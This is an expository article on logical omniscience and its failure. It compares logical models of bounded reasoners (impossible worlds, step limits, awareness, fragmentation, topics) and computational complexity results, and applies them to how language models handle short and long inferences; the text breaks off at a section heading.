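# Logical non-omniscience in AI systems and their errors on easy and hard inferences

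## Logical omniscience and the difference between easy and hard inferences

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical consequence of what one believes, including every logical truth. No person or computer has it. Logical non-omniscience, the failure to believe some of those consequences, is compatible with good reasoning. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The topic comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, where omniscience emerged in the 1960s as an unwanted side effect of the standard theory. The topic has since become a practical matter for artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, often reject a plain contradiction yet miss a conclusion many steps away, and they sometimes get a short inference wrong after solving a hard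 problem.

### Consequence, consistency and contradiction

A conclusion is a *logical consequence* of some premises if it cannot be false while they are all true. For example, "the streets are wet" is a consequence of "it rains" and "if it rains, the streets are wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes two ways to make this definition precise. In the first, a conclusion follows if there are no counterexamples, which are circumstances where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the second, a conclusion follows if there is a proof, which is a series of small steps from the premises to the conclusion. Each step applies one rule, such as modus ponens, which allows us to infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q".

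For ordinary first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some"), the definitions of consequence by proofs and by counterexamples pick out the same conclusions. But the counterexample definition depends only on whether a counterexample exists. It ignores the length of the proof, so it treats a conclusion one step away the same as one a million steps away. Much of the trouble with omniscience comes from building a theory of belief on the counterexample definition.

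A *theorem* is a statement that has a proof from the axioms of a theory or, in pure logic, from no premises. "It rains or it does not rain" is a theorem of logic, and "there is no largest prime number" is a theorem of arithmetic. A set of statements is *consistent* if they could all be true together, like "it rains" and "the shops are open". An *explicit contradiction* is a statement and its negation, both stated, such as "it rains" and "it does not rain". A *hidden contradiction* is a set of statements that cannot all be true, though none of them is the negation of another, such as "it rains", "if it rains, the streets are wet" and "the streets are not wet". This example is easy to spot, but it would be much harder if a few hundred conditionals linked the rain to the wet streets.

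### Why possible worlds make every believer omniscient

The standard theory of belief goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way things could be. Hintikka's basic assumption, quoted in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang, 2023), was that an attitude such as belief divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that are incompatible with it.

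The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard. There may or may not be a hen in it, and there may or may not be a dog, so there are four possible worlds. Zoe hears the hen clucking, and the dog never barks. She can therefore exclude the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the remaining two apart. She knows that there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them does. In general, an agent believes p if and only if p is true at every world that the agent has not excluded.

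Suppose an agent believes p, and q is a logical consequence of p. Then p is true at every world the agent has not excluded, and since no possible world makes p true and q false, q is true at all of those worlds too. The agent therefore believes q, by the definition of belief.

The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold at every world, whichever worlds the agent has excluded. The axioms give the same result without mentioning worlds. The standard systems contain a rule that if φ is a theorem then so is Bφ, where Bφ means "the agent believes φ", and an axiom B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). If φ → ψ is a theorem, the rule yields B(φ → ψ), and the axiom then leads from Bφ to Bψ. The theory describes agents with conflicting beliefs no better than ignorant ones. No world makes all their beliefs true, so either they have no worlds left and count as believing everything, or the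 theory excludes them by requiring that at least one world remain.

A person can meet this standard in a small enough domain. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us*, imagines Jill, who believes one statement and also believes that two others are either both true or both false. That leaves two combinations of truth values, and Jill can test any compound of the three statements against both. She still has to do the calculation before she can answer. With 100 unrelated statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations before her beliefs rule any out.

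Hintikka himself wrote that somebody who knows that p "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the two are complicated. His first response was to keep the rules and reinterpret them: if a person would accept an argument from what he knows to q, then he cannot defend saying that he does not know whether q. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that this defence fails. Hintikka's logic also covers sentences too long for any physical being to parse and logicians who reject a rule that the argument needs, and in neither case would the person accept the argument. If one drops the requirement that the person accept it, only the claim that q is provable from p remains, which nobody had disputed. The theory still works as an account of what is *implicit* in someone's knowledge, and Jago grants that the idealization is harmless in some applications.

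By 1975 Hintikka had given up the assumption that everything a person regards as possible is logically possible. Because people cannot follow consequences indefinitely, they have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". This idea led to models with impossible worlds. Jago rejects the alternative, that deduction never yields new information, because mathematicians plainly learned something when the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared.

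Logical omniscience is also a family of conditions, some much less absurd than others. Jago lists seven, from knowing every valid sentence, however long, to knowing p whenever one knows "p and q". Hardly anyone would want to give up the last one. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) therefore treats the problem as balancing how far a logical system idealizes its agents against what those agents can do.

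### Wet streets and Goldbach's conjecture

*A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, by Bjerring and Skipper, uses two cases to show what a balanced theory would need to capture. In the first, a person believes that it rains and that it rains only if the streets are wet. If asked whether the streets are wet, she can immediately say yes. In the second, a person believes the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, may well follow from them, but she has no opinion on it, which is not a failing on her part.

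The possible-worlds theory cannot distinguish between these two people. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so on the usual understanding it holds at every possible world. The theory therefore implies that everybody already believes the conjecture if it is true, and already believes it is false if it is false. Parikh points out that if it is false, arithmetic alone can refute it, because some even number is not the sum of two primes and trying all the smaller primes would confirm this.

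Bjerring and Skipper call the person in the wet-streets example *logically competent* because she can infer at least the *trivial consequences* of what she believes. A consequence is trivial if she can reach it within some small fixed number n of applications of the rules in a set R. If n is zero, nothing is trivial, and as n grows without limit, everything provable becomes trivial. The definition requires only that she be able to infer these consequences. If it required her to believe every trivial consequence of her beliefs, she would be logically omniscient, because each consequence she believed would have further trivial consequences that she must also believe. The description also fits machines, such as the proof generator for classical logic that Bjerring and Skipper mention. It applies only correct rules but is not omniscient because its computing power is limited.

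### What makes an inference hard

In *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Thomason (2016) adopts this question as a formulation of the whole problem: "What can be readily inferred from a given evidential basis?" He doubts that anyone is close to an adequate answer. The question is hard partly because an inference can be difficult to draw for quite different reasons.

An inference may be hard simply because it takes many steps. Suppose someone believes p₁ and a thousand conditionals: if p₁ then p₂, if p₂ then p₃, and so on. Getting to p₁₀₀₁ takes a thousand applications of modus ponens. The next step is always clear, so the reasoner needs only patience and an accurate memory. This kind of difficulty is usually measured by *depth*, the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion. Depth depends on the choice of rules and axioms. Parikh notes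 that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is very short. The choice of rules matters as much. Bjerring and Skipper observe that a reasoner who has only modus tollens (from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p") can draw exactly one conclusion from those two premises, however many steps are allowed.

An inference can also be hard because its steps, though few, are hard to find. Thomason's example is factoring the product of two very large primes. Guessing two primes at random "can" in a sense do this in one step, since a lucky guess would be enough and a single multiplication would confirm it. In practice, with large enough numbers, the known algorithms would take longer than the expected life of the universe, and standard encryption depends on this. Similarly, a one-page proof can take years to find and minutes to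 check. The theory of NP-completeness gives one way to make the gap between finding and checking precise.

Finally, an inference may be short and require hardly any search but still be unfamiliar to the person making it. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of inferring "it is not the case that p and not q" from "if not q, then not p". An experienced logician may see this at once, while a first-year philosophy student may not. Their framework represents the difference by giving the two people different values of n or different rules. This seems right for differences in logical training, but it fits less well when familiarity depends on subject matter or wording. A rule such as modus ponens applies to any statements of the right form, so no choice of R describes a reasoner who can apply it to statements about rain and streets but not to statements containing invented words. A system that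 learned to reason from examples of text may be uneven in this way.

The distinction between length and search affects how to interpret experiments. Lengthening a chain of conditionals tests whether a model can carry out many steps, but barely tests whether it can find the right ones. If a model fails on a two-step problem with odd wording, neither length nor search is likely to explain the failure.

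### Three faults that look alike

A reasoner can miss a consequence, hold conflicting claims, or draw a conclusion that does not follow. Only missing a consequence is non-omniscience in the strict sense.

Parikh distinguishes failing to endorse a conclusion from denying it. To endorse a sentence is to choose "Yes" when asked whether one thinks it is true. Someone who endorses p and "if p then q" but does not endorse q is *incomplete*. If she also denies q, Parikh calls her *incoherent*, because her answers together imply a contradiction. A test that marks both "Not sure" and "No" as wrong therefore fails to distinguish these two errors.

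Conflicting beliefs are usually also incomplete, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and people rarely accept all of those consequences. Parikh thinks this is fortunate. In his example, a person holds that all men are equal but, when asked, denies that Gandhi and Hitler are equals. That person is still unlikely to agree that pigs fly. Beliefs can also be incomplete without conflicting, since someone who suspends judgment about Goldbach's conjecture may just be missing a consequence of what they already believe.

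Drawing a conclusion that does not follow is a separate kind of error. If all swans observed so far have been white, it does not follow that Smoothy, a swan, is white. Even a logically omniscient reasoner could make this mistake, by adding "Smoothy is white" to its beliefs and then believing everything that follows from the enlarged set. Sometimes a bad conclusion also conflicts with the premises. Parikh cites a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The correct answer, 5 cents, takes two lines of algebra, yet 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong.

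### What a language model believes

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

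Here, "the model believes p" means that the model answers yes to p under a stated elicitation. An *elicitation* is the way someone questions a model to obtain its answer or its degree of confidence. This use of "believes" extends Parikh's notion of endorsement from people to programs, and it leaves open whether models have beliefs in any richer sense.

The way a question is asked affects people's answers too. In Plato's *Meno*, which Parikh uses as his opening example, Socrates asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square of side two. The boy first answers four, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight, and then three, which gives nine. After more questions, he agrees that the answer is the diagonal of the original square. Parikh describes the boy as both incoherent and incomplete at the start, although he already knew some arithmetic and geometry. With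 a language model, an experimenter can ask for an immediate yes or no, which is close to Bjerring and Skipper's test for competence, or let the model write a chain of thought first. The two methods can produce different answers to the same question, so that the model draws the consequence under one but misses it under the other.

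## Logical models of reasoners who see only some consequences

The possible-worlds theory makes every believer logically omniscient because all its worlds obey the laws of logic. One fix, proposed by Hintikka in 1975, is to add *impossible worlds* that don't obey them. He suggested using Veikko Rantala's urn models for this. In an urn model, checking a statement about "every" or "some" object is like drawing balls from an urn whose contents may change between draws. Someone who draws only a few times may miss a contradiction that more draws would reveal.

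The definition of belief stays the same, except that the worlds an agent has not excluded may include impossible ones. The Peano axioms can be true at all of those worlds while Goldbach's conjecture is false at some of them, so she can believe the axioms without believing the conjecture. The hard part is making sure that she can still draw easy conclusions, such as that the streets are wet.

If impossible worlds obey no logical laws, then for any two different statements there is a world where one is true and the other is not. Bjerring and Skipper point out that a believer then need not believe any consequence of what she believes. She could accept "it rains and it is cold" without accepting "it rains". This theory also fails to separate the wet streets from Goldbach's conjecture, because it doesn't guarantee that she believes either one.

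If impossible worlds obey a weaker logic instead, the believer is omniscient in that logic. Rasmussen (the Skipper of Bjerring and Skipper) discusses a version in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (2015) where a sentence and its negation have independent truth values. Modus ponens fails there. At a world where "it rains" and "it does not rain" are both true, the second makes "if it rains, the streets are wet" true even if the streets are dry. The believer may therefore believe that it rains, and that the streets are wet if it rains, without believing that the streets are wet. But "p and q" still follows from p and q, so she automatically believes every conjunction of her beliefs, even those with ten thousand parts, which hardly anyone does.

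Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, also objects that the contradictions in such worlds are too obvious. Someone who does not know whether a statement is a theorem regards both answers as open, even though one is impossible, but she does not think that some number might be its own successor. Jago quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who distinguished "subtly" from "blatantly" impossible situations and admitted that he did not understand the distinction.

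### Why closure under easy inferences collapses

Bjerring and Jago both showed that we cannot model a reasoner as believing all the trivial consequences of her beliefs but not necessarily the others.

Suppose a reasoner believes p₁ and the nine conditionals p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃, and so on up to p₉→p₁₀. Her only rule is modus ponens, and a consequence is trivial for her if she can reach it in at most three applications. If she believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs, she believes p₄, which is three applications away from p₁. Since p₄ is then one of her beliefs, and p₇ is three applications away from it, she also believes p₇, and by the same argument p₁₀. She therefore believes every proposition in the chain despite the three-step limit, and the same would be true of a longer chain.

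The general argument is just as short. Bjerring and Skipper list three conditions that nobody can satisfy together:

- She believes all the premises in a set Γ.
- She believes every trivial consequence of what she believes.
- She does not believe q, although the rules in R yield q from Γ.

Since the rules yield q, there is a sequence of statements q₁, q₂, ..., q in which each follows from the premises and earlier statements by one application of a rule. One application is trivial as long as n is at least 1. She believes the premises, so she believes q₁, then q₂, and so on up to q. If R is complete for classical logic, q can be any classical consequence of her beliefs, so she is logically omniscient.

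The argument does not rely on worlds, so the same problem arises for a theory that represents beliefs as a plain list of sentences. The argument also implies that anyone who is not omniscient must miss at least one trivial consequence of what she believes, which Jago calls an *epistemic oversight*. If the reasoner above does not believe p₁₀, then somewhere in the chain she believes one statement and the conditional leading to the next, but not the next statement.

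Rasmussen argues that knowledge is not closed even under simple rules, such as inferring "p and q" from p and q. A person may know φ and ψ but fail to know ((φ∧ψ)∧ψ)∧(ψ∧((φ∧ψ)∧(ψ∧φ))), which follows by applying this rule repeatedly. He thinks it is easy to imagine a similar case for any other rule. He therefore requires a good theory to close knowledge under no rule except the inference of a statement from itself, while still allowing a reasoner who knows the premises and the rule to draw the conclusion if she has the resources.

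Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, disagree about at least the rule for taking conjunctions apart. They hold that nobody can know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late, because the second fact is part of the first and no inference is needed. This seems plausible, and Rasmussen's example does not refute it. Joining statements together produces endlessly longer sentences, so a limited reasoner must stop somewhere. Taking conjunctions apart produces only shorter sentences, and a finite set of beliefs has finitely many parts.

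### Separating belief from the ability to infer

Bjerring and Skipper avoid the collapse by describing separately what a reasoner believes and what she can infer. They write Γ ⊢ⁿ q, relative to a set of rules R, if q is inferable from Γ in at most n applications of those rules. Besides Bp, for "she believes p", their language contains ⟨n⟩Bp, for "she believes p after some n steps of reasoning". The truth clauses are:

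- Bp is true if and only if p is true at every world she has not excluded, possible or impossible.
- ⟨n⟩Bp is true if and only if, at every world she has not excluded, p is either true already or inferable in n steps from what is true there.

The second clause relies on a model of reasoning as movement between worlds. Each impossible world has *expansions*, which are impossible worlds that keep everything true at the original and add only statements inferable from it within n steps. For example, if the only truths at a world are "if p then q" and "not q", one of its expansions adds "not p" by modus tollens. When the reasoner thinks, she replaces each impossible world with one of its expansions. Possible worlds stay as they are, since they already contain all their consequences. The impossible worlds obey no laws, and the reasoner's competence comes entirely from the moves she can make between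 them.

It follows that if she believes some premises and q is inferable from them in n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bq is true. Steps also add together, so if she can come to believe p in one step and "if p then q" in two, she can come to believe q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the last step is inferring q from those two beliefs.

In the earlier chain, the reasoner starts with only her ten beliefs and can take three steps at a time. She does not believe p₄, but ⟨3⟩Bp₄ is true, so she can say yes when asked whether p₄ is true. ⟨3⟩Bp₅ is false because p₅ is four steps away. The collapse does not happen, because she can reason only from beliefs she already has, and being able to infer p₄ does not make it one of them.

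The order of questions therefore matters. She cannot say yes if someone asks about p₁₀ straight away, but she can if they first ask about p₄ and then p₇. Each answer gives her a new belief, from which the next proposition is three steps away. In symbols, ⟨3⟩Bp₁₀ is false but ⟨3⟩⟨3⟩⟨3⟩Bp₁₀ is true. This assumes that she remembers her answers and gets three fresh steps for every question. Socrates does something similar in the *Meno*, where his questions lead the boy to a conclusion he could not reach alone.

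Jago instead ranks impossible worlds by the size of the smallest proof that exposes a contradiction in them. A world counts as a real possibility for the reasoner only if this proof is large enough, and "large enough" is vague, as "tall" is. He compares a reasoner's chain of inferences to a series of colour samples that runs from red to orange in tiny steps, where nobody can say which sample is the last red one. On his theory, reasoners do overlook some trivial consequences of what they know. But it is never determinate that someone fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what she determinately knows, so nobody can rationally identify a specific oversight.

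Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing an artificial agent that believes only p₁ and the conditionals, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not believe, so it is not vague which trivial consequence it fails to believe. They also ask how Jago can explain a reasoner who correctly answers yes to every question about the trivial consequences of her beliefs, although on his account she must have failed to believe at least one of them.

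Much of this dispute depends on what counts as believing. Jago's test for implicit belief, which he calls good but fallible, is whether a sincere and attentive person would agree if asked. By that test, the reasoner who can take three steps believes p₄ all along, whereas Bjerring and Skipper say she believes it only after inferring it. Even on Jago's test, her beliefs stop at an exact point, because the example limits her to three steps. Real people have no such exact limit, and for them the comparison with colours seems right.

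Counting steps also treats all rules as equally difficult. Rasmussen assigns each rule its own amount of effort, which one can think of as the time it takes to apply. Suppose someone knows "not not p" and "if p then q". She can come to know "p and q" by removing the double negation, applying modus ponens and joining the two results, and the total effort is the sum for the three steps. Rasmussen assumes she forgets nothing along the way. *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021) combines impossible worlds with a similar account of effort, so its reasoner can continue only as far as her cognitive resources allow.

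### Awareness and algorithms

Lack of awareness, as well as limited effort, can restrict what a reasoner knows. In 1988, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed that a person must be *aware* of a statement to know it. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* says that an agent knows p if and only if p is true at every world she considers possible and p is in her awareness set, which is a list of sentences. In the version common in economics, she is unaware of certain basic statements and therefore of every sentence that contains them. For example, someone considering the possible outcomes of a military attack may never have thought of some of them, so she cannot know whether they will happen.

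Awareness models work less well when someone has thought of a question but cannot answer it. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice, who does not know whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, an awareness model can describe her with a single world where n is prime, and leave "n is prime" off the list of statements she is aware of. But Alice has the question in mind and thinks either answer could be right. Impossible worlds describe this more naturally, with one world where n is prime and another where it is not.

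*Algorithmic knowledge*, a theory by Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, defines what an agent knows by what she can compute. The agent has a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any statement, and she knows p if and only if it returns "Yes" for p. Halpern and Pucella's main example is an eavesdropper who can split messages into parts and decrypt them with keys she has, but cannot break a cipher. Suppose she intercepts an encrypted text and another message that contains the key. Her procedure extracts the key, decrypts the text and returns "Yes" for the statement that she has the plaintext. Without the key, she cannot get the plaintext, even if a codebreaker with unlimited time could.

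A reasoner who tries every derivation of up to n steps is a special case of this theory. The theory also covers procedures that are hard to describe with any set of inference rules, including faulty procedures. For example, a procedure that returns "Yes" for both p and "not p" describes someone with conflicting beliefs, whereas the step-counting model with correct rules can explain only missing beliefs.

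### Fragments and topics

People often know all the premises of an argument but fail to put them together. Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the conflict because he used these beliefs on different occasions. He and Robert Stalnaker developed the *fragmentation* theory, in which a person has several belief states, or fragments, each consistent and closed under logical consequence. She believes p if at least one fragment includes p. She can therefore believe p in one fragment and q in another without believing "p and q".

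The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo connect fragments to the purposes for which someone can use a piece of information. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one. Their model specifies what information is available to a person for each task, so it does not give a single answer to what she knows.

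Jago accepts that people have fragmented beliefs but denies that this explains every missed consequence. He imagines someone attempting a difficult derivation with all the premises written on the page in front of her, so that she is clearly considering them together. If the premises are in a single fragment, the theory implies that she already believes everything that follows from them. The only difficult step in a proof would then be joining the premises with "and". This objection seems decisive against fragmentation as a complete theory, since mathematicians spend years on problems whose premises fit on one page.

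In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation promising but crude. People can typically put together two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He is more critical of impossible worlds. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two more moves. The player knew where the opponent's bishop could go and what his own replies would be. Schwarz asks what impossible situation the player had in mind when he thought the move was safe, such as one where the bishop could not move there. No answer seems plausible, because the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

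Bjerring and Skipper can answer Schwarz's question because their impossible worlds are just sets of sentences. The relevant world contains all the facts about the individual moves but not the sentence "this move allows checkmate". Schwarz, however, thinks a good model should not assume that people store information as sentences. He would prefer a theory of how people retrieve information from memory and convert it into the form they need. He is unsure that a simple one exists, because the failures may depend on details of the mind that follow no general pattern.

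Hawke and colleagues also use fragments, but add *topics*. On their theory, the content of a sentence consists of the set of worlds where it is true and its topic, which is what it is about. A person knows p in a given frame of mind if and only if p is true at all the worlds compatible with her knowledge in that frame, and the topic of p is part of what that knowledge is about. They borrow an example from Stalnaker in which King William III of England might have known that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William did not know this because he had no concept of nuclear war.

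They also argue that reasoning can destroy knowledge. Suppose Mary has filled in her tax return very carefully and knows that it contains no mistakes. In another frame of mind, she knows that her accountant has reported a mistake in it. He is very reliable, but this time he is wrong. When she puts the two together, she reasonably stops believing that the return is free of mistakes, so she loses something she knew and never concludes that the accountant's report is wrong. Rasmussen's logic rules this out because its reasoners never lose knowledge by reasoning.

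The theory deliberately ignores limits on computation, and its definition of knowledge has an awkward result. Suppose a mathematician knows, in a single frame of mind, that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false. A sentence and its negation have the same topic, so her knowledge in that frame covers the topic of the conjecture. If the conjecture is true at every possible world, she meets both conditions in the definition and therefore counts as knowing it. Yet Hawke and colleagues say that someone can fully understand the statement that the number e is irrational without knowing that it is true.

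### Bounded suppositions and minimal rationality

The logician Marcello D'Agostino and his colleagues developed *depth-bounded logics*, which classify inferences by how much supposition they need. At depth 0, a reasoner uses only information she actually has, with rules such as modus ponens and modus tollens. At depth 1, she may also suppose that some statement is true, then suppose that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. At depth k, she may nest such suppositions up to k deep. For example, she may believe "if the train is late, Ann takes a taxi" and "if the train is not late, Ann takes a taxi". At depth 0, she cannot conclude that Ann takes a taxi, because she does not know whether the train is late. At depth 1, she can reach that conclusion by considering both cases.

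Depth in this sense does not depend on the number of steps. A thousand successive applications of modus ponens still have depth 0. The theory captures a real difficulty, that of keeping track of suppositions within suppositions. But a reasoner whose beliefs are closed under the rules of depth 0 is omniscient with respect to those rules, so Rasmussen's argument against closure applies to her.

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) avoids exact limits. To count as having beliefs, a person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help her get what she wants. She must also sometimes remove inconsistencies from her beliefs. An example from Bjerring and Skipper shows why some such condition is needed. Someone in fragile health believes that it is snowing heavily and that she should wear a winter jacket when it does. Normally she puts on the jacket,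 and to explain this we have to assume she drew the conclusion. If she never drew such conclusions, her beliefs would explain nothing she did. Forgetting the jacket once is compatible with Cherniak's condition, which does not determine which inferences she will make.

### Whether open settings make the theory empty

Bjerring and Skipper leave the set of inference rules R and the number of reasoning steps n unspecified so that their theory can apply to many kinds of reasoner. A critic could say that the theory therefore predicts nothing, because we can explain any missed inference by saying that the reasoner's n was too small or that her R lacked the rule.

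Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, the awareness, algorithmic and impossible-worlds approaches each have a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In their general form, these theories can therefore describe any finite pattern of knowledge. The awareness model for such a list can have the agent consider no worlds possible. Every sentence is then true at all the worlds she considers possible, because there are none, so her awareness set alone determines what she knows. The awareness and impossible-worlds models become more restrictive if the agent has to consider at least one genuinely possible world, since she then cannot know statements that contradict one another. The algorithmic model remains just as permissive, because what its agent knows depends only on her procedure.

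Once R is fixed, Bjerring and Skipper's theory does rule out some patterns of answers. Suppose the reasoner with the ten-statement chain uses only modus ponens. In separate tests, each starting from the original premises, she says yes to p₄ but not to p₅, so her n must be 3. The theory then predicts that she will say yes to p₂ and p₃ and fail on everything from p₅ to p₁₀, but that she will say yes to p₇ if asked about p₄ first. If she says yes to p₄ but not to p₃, no value of n fits.

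Bjerring and Skipper assume that anything inferable from some premises in n steps is still inferable in n steps when more premises are added. So if a reasoner can infer p₄ from four premises but not after someone mixes in fifty irrelevant ones, their theory is wrong about her, whatever R and n are. This is because ⟨n⟩Bp requires only that a short derivation exist, however hard it is to find. Their language also has an operator [n] for what holds after *any* n steps of reasoning. But she could use those steps to infer only what she already believes, so [n]Bp is true exactly when Bp is. The theory can therefore describe what a reasoner might infer and what she is certain to end up believing, but not how likely she is to find a proof.

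Jago leaves less open because he fixes the rules. He measures an inference by the number of lines, or nodes, in its smallest proof in a standard system. Inferring p from "p and q" takes 2, modus ponens takes 3, modus tollens takes 5, and getting from "not both p and q" to "not p or not q" takes 7. Going from p₁ to p₄ in the chain also takes 7, and going to p₁₀ takes 19. Jago does not offer these numbers as predictions of which inferences people find hardest, although they could be used that way. He says that his measure concerns what the meanings of the logical words require, not what people find obvious. To predict how a particular reasoner will do, one would have to measure separately which rules she uses and how much effort each one takes her. Solaki takes a step in this direction by using psychological experiments.

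### The errors each model predicts

The ten-statement chain shows how the models differ more clearly than their definitions do. Four of the models do not predict that a longer chain is harder. On the economists' version of awareness, a reasoner who knows the ten premises is aware of p₁₀, because the last conditional contains it, so she knows p₁₀ immediately. On the topic theory, she also knows it immediately if all the premises are in one frame of mind, since they already cover the topic of p₁₀. Fragmentation gives the same result if the premises are in a single fragment, and depth-bounded logic gives it because the chain needs no suppositions.

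| Model | Result on the chain | Where errors should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds without laws | May miss even p₂ | Anywhere, in no particular pattern |
| Impossible worlds with a weaker logic | Reaches p₁₀ if the logic includes modus ponens | On inferences that need a missing rule, even short ones |
| Limited steps (Bjerring and Skipper) | Reaches p₄ if n is 3 | Beyond n steps, with fewer errors after questions about intermediate steps |
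| Costs for rules (Rasmussen) | Stops when the budget runs out | On long proofs, and on short ones with costly rules |
| Vague limits (Jago) | Stops at no definite point | On conclusions whose smallest proof is large |
| Awareness | Reaches p₁₀ | On conclusions that contain something the reasoner has never thought of |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Depends on the procedure | Wherever the procedure returns "?" or a wrong answer |
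| Fragmentation | Reaches p₁₀ within one fragment, but may miss p₂ otherwise | On premises that the reasoner uses in different contexts |
| Topics (Hawke and colleagues) | Reaches p₁₀ within one frame of mind | On new subject matter, or on premises from different frames |
| Depth-bounded logic | Reaches p₁₀ | On proofs with many nested suppositions |
| Minimal rationality | Reaches some of the conclusions if they are useful | Mostly on inferences that do not serve the reasoner's goals |

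If a reasoner does worse as the chain gets longer, with all the premises on one page and nothing unfamiliar in them, this is evidence for a limit on steps or effort. Awareness, fragments, topics and nested suppositions do not explain it. But suppose she reaches p₁₀ and then misses a two-step inference that also needs only modus ponens. No single step limit n fits both results, and neither does a fixed limit on total effort if every use of modus ponens takes the same effort. Fragmentation could explain the miss if she learned the premises in different contexts, and so could the topic theory, which also uses fragments. Unfamiliar subject matter could not explain it, because the conclusion is already part of a conditional she knows. If she had all the premises together, only the most permissive models are left, such as algorithmic knowledge with an unspecified procedure, and these would have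 fitted any other result too.

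## What computational complexity says about cheap and costly inferences

The algorithmic model of knowledge does not specify the reasoner's procedure, but computational complexity theory establishes limits that hold for every procedure. It measures a task's difficulty by how fast the computing time grows with the length n of the input. Researchers usually count a task as feasible if some program solves every instance in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have such a program.

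### From a lookup to an endless search

A program can find an explicit contradiction in a list of statements by reading the list once, adding each statement to an index and looking up its negation. A thousand statements take about a thousand lookups.

Checking entailment from simple if-then rules takes hardly more time. A *Horn clause*, as used here, is a plain fact or a rule such as "if a and b, then c", without "or" or "not". For every rule, the program keeps a count of the conditions it has not yet established. Each time it establishes a fact, it lowers the count of every rule that has that fact as a condition. When a count reaches zero, it adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. It handles each condition of each rule at most once, so the total time is proportional to the combined length of the rules. The chain of conditionals from p₁ to p₁₀₀₁ consists of Horn clauses, and a program reaches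 the end of it in a few thousand operations. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, remarks that problems that can be solved this quickly are rarely expressive enough. For example, Horn clauses cannot express that Ann takes either the train or a taxi.

Inference takes much more computing time once statements can combine "or" and "not" freely. One assignment of truth values that makes all the statements true is enough to show that they are consistent, and a program can check that assignment quickly. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short certificate of this kind. In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that propositional consistency is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time program for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a program or proved that none exists, and all known methods take exponential time on the worst instances.

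In propositional logic, a conclusion q follows from some premises exactly when no truth assignment makes the premises true and q false. One such assignment is enough to show that q doesn't follow, so propositional entailment belongs to co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short certificate. A single assignment can't show that q does follow, and if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, some entailments have no short certificate of any kind.

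When sentences can contain "every" and "some", there is no upper limit on the computation an inference can take. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. A program that lists all proofs will eventually reach a proof of any valid sentence, but it may search forever if the sentence is not valid.

### Checking a proof and finding one

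A program checks a proof by testing whether each line follows from earlier ones by one of the rules, which takes time polynomial in the proof's length. To find a proof, the program also has to choose the lines. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10³⁰ ways to write thirty lines, and most of them don't prove the statement. If P equalled NP, a program could find any reasonably short proof in polynomial time, so the gap between finding and checking depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, as does the difficulty of checking consistency.

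Checking a proof is fast only relative to the proof's length, and a proof may be far longer than the theorem it proves. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) compares two results. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone prove it. By contrast, the proof of the Four Colour Theorem produced with the program Coq contains enough information for a computer to verify the theorem, though probably not for a person to do so.

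### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

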